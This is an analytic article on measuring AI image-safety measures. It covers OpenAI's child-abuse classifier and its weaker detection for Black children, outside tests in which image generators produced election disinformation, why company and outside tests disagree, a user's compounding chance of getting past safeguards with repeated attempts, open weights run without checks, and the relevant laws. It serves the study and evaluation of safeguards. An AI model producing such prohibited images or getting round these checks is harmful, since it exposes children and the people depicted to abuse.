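OpenAI compared the new classifier with its existing tool on user-uploaded pictures. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that the classifier would flag an estimated 48 percent fewer pictures while finding about as many abusive ones. If the existing tool flagged 1,000 pictures and 200 were abusive, the classifier would flag 520 and still find about 200, so precision would rise from 20 to 38 percent. That is a large improvement for the people who have to look at every flagged picture. The comparison doesn't measure recall, because both tools could find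 the same number of abusive pictures and miss many more.

Three companies tested the classifier before its release, but their results are hard to compare because each measured something different. At fal, which hosts image models, reviewers confirmed 72 percent of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material, which gives the precision of those flags only. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban, a rate that depends on the company's rules for banning users. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90 percent of cases in which drawings or animations sexualised children, which is its recall for one kind of picture.

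Precision also depends on how rare the material is. Suppose a hypothetical classifier has a recall of 90 percent and wrongly flags one innocent picture in 1,000. On a test set of 1,000 abusive and 1,000 innocent pictures, it makes 900 correct flags and one false one, so its precision is 99.9 percent. On 10 million uploads, of which 1,000 are abusive, it still makes 900 correct flags but also about 10,000 false ones, and its precision falls to 8 percent. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) notes that OpenAI's card explains this difference between test results and real traffic. ROOST is a nonprofit that offers free safety software and helped launch the classifier described in the card.

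To get the classifier, an organisation must have a way for people to review flagged pictures and report abuse to NCMEC. ROOST's program Coop provides review queues, a reporting system and an appeals procedure, so a small company doesn't have to build these itself.

#### Whom the classifier misses

The classifier's most troubling weakness is its lower detection rate for images of Black people. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a set of known abuse images, the classifier's main signal flagged 61.3 percent of those tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 percent for the other groups. It therefore missed 39 percent of the images tagged as Black and 10 to 16 percent of the rest. If the test images resemble those in circulation, abuse of Black children is two and a half to four times as likely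 to escape detection. ROOST adds that the classifier is also weaker on images of the youngest children, and that OpenAI has not tested it on video.

This demographic bias differs from that of a model that draws every surgeon as a man, because it affects who gets protection. The pictures that the classifier fails to flag all show real or simulated abuse. Human labelling did not prevent the bias. The training data may include too few images of Black children. The tags may also be unreliable, since Rodriguez and colleagues object that American racial categories don't measure how people look. They want OpenAI to find the cause and show improvement.

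They nevertheless welcome the card, because the developers of comparable classifiers publish none, so no one can say whether those tools have a smaller or larger gap. Their assessment is not fully independent, as one of its five authors, Camille François, works at ROOST. But they argue that a company that hides a weakness leaves it in place, and they did draw attention to the least flattering numbers.

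Other developers mostly describe what safeguards they use. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* says that Google's Content Safety API sorts pictures and videos by how urgently a person should review them. Runway's *Our Approach to Child Safety* describes layers much like OpenAI's: hash matching and a classifier for whatever users upload, other classifiers for attempts to create abusive content, and a permanent ban for violations. Such lists help to show whether a company has neglected an obvious precaution, but not what share of the abuse its checks catch.

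On the same day, OpenAI also introduced a warning that interrupts attempts to find abusive material through ChatGPT, explains the consequences and suggests where to get help. OpenAI then removes the conversation and suspends the user's access for 24 hours, except to specialist support. Repeated violations can lead to longer suspensions, closure of the account or a report to the authorities. Organisations that work to prevent child abuse, including the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, advised on the design. OpenAI has not yet shown whether such warnings change what people do.

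ROOST notes that a few companies submit the overwhelming majority of reports to child safety hotlines, while thousands report too little or nothing. If those thousands start using classifiers, the number of reports will probably rise, and readers could mistake this for a rise in abuse.

### What outside testers find

Researchers still obtained prohibited pictures from leading products in 2026. The Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, tested in the spring and again in the autumn whether image generators would create election disinformation. It published the second results on 22 October, twelve days before the midterm elections. Of the six generators it retested, only one company's showed real improvement. In *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, Ahmed and Doyle (2026) conclude that the major models had become more willing to create fake election images.

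Repeating a test is a good way to measure change, because harder questions can't explain a difference between the spring and autumn results. The result also gives reason not to assume that safeguards improve along with the models. But the test measures only what generators will produce, not how many such pictures circulated before the election or whether they changed anyone's vote.

OpenAI's figures on political pictures look far more reassuring, with only 0.35 percent of test prompts producing an unsafe picture. Both results can be correct because company and outside tests differ in several ways.

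The choice of test prompts has a large effect on the measured failure rate. OpenAI reported that Images 2.0 let through prohibited pictures for 0.9 percent of prompts in its April card and 1.64 percent in its September card. The company may have changed the safeguards in between, but different prompts are a more likely explanation. Since one developer's results for the same product can differ by a factor of almost two, a gap between two organisations' results is not surprising.

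OpenAI and outside testers also judge the pictures differently. OpenAI uses a model as its grader and takes the consensus of ten judgements, which removes random errors but not consistent ones. If the grader and the safety reasoning model both miss some kind of harm, OpenAI's test will count the picture as safe. Outside testers usually judge the pictures by eye, so their own values affect the results, but they are unlikely to miss the same harms as the system under test.

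The organisations also define failure differently. OpenAI counts pictures that break its policies, while an outside group counts pictures it considers harmful. If a generator drew an invented poll worker throwing ballots into a river, a company whose rules focus on real politicians might call the picture a legitimate illustration, while an election researcher would call it disinformation. In the hijab test, too, a company's rule differed from another view of harm.

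Finally, the success rate per prompt understates a persistent user's chance of getting past the safeguards. If each attempt had an independent 1.09 percent chance of success, a user who made ten attempts would have about a 10 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows why companies also monitor accounts and suspend users who keep trying.

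A shared test that no company controls would settle some of these differences. According to ROOST, OpenAI calls for independent benchmarking of such tools in its card for the abuse classifier, and ROOST has begun its own research into their accuracy. No comparable effort covers all the kinds of images discussed in OpenAI's system cards.

### When anyone can download the model

All of these checks run on the company's computers. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, people can run it on their own machines without any checks, watermark or monitoring. OpenAI keeps the weights of its image models private, but its April figures give an idea of what would happen if it published them. Without the two checks, standard mode would have delivered a prohibited picture for 22 percent of the test prompts instead of 0.9 percent.

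For open models such as Stable Diffusion, the protection has to be in the weights. Developers can use safety training or leave harmful material out of the training data. OpenAI removes child sexual abuse material from its training data so that the model doesn't learn to produce it. Filtering the data is harder to undo than a check that can be switched off, because the model never learned the material. However, anyone with suitable pictures can still fine-tune an open model on them.

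Many people use open models through a hosting service, which can add its own checks. A free classifier could make the most difference here, because a small host is unlikely to have built one. It offers no protection against someone who runs the model at home and doesn't want to check the results.

### What the law requires

The law can, at least in principle, be enforced against that person, and it applies regardless of company policy. It also partly settles whose judgement counts. If a sexual picture of a real woman is illegal without her consent, it remains illegal even if most raters don't find it offensive.

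In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate pictures of an identifiable person without their consent, including pictures made with AI. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' content have had to remove such a picture within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows, and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. Because these duties fall on publishers and platforms, they require little of a developer whose model produces a picture that never leaves the user's computer. The short deadline may also lead platforms to remove lawful pictures, because deleting a picture is quicker than checking whether the complaint is true.

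England and Wales go further in one respect, by making it an offence to create or request an intimate picture of an adult without their consent, even if nobody shares it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created this offence, which has been in force since February 2026. The Online Safety Act separately requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, but as the Grok case showed, it may not apply to the developer of the model.

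The European Union's new ban on AI "nudification" applies to the tools themselves, so developers can't leave responsibility for the images to whoever publishes them. The ban should be fairly simple to enforce against a company with a public product, but it will be much harder to enforce against an anonymous hobbyist who shares a modified open model.

What these laws cover also depends on how they define an intimate picture. The American act covers exposed genitals, women's exposed nipples and sexual acts. An edit that puts a colleague in a bikini or removes her hijab will usually fall outside that definition, even if she finds the picture as humiliating as a nude.
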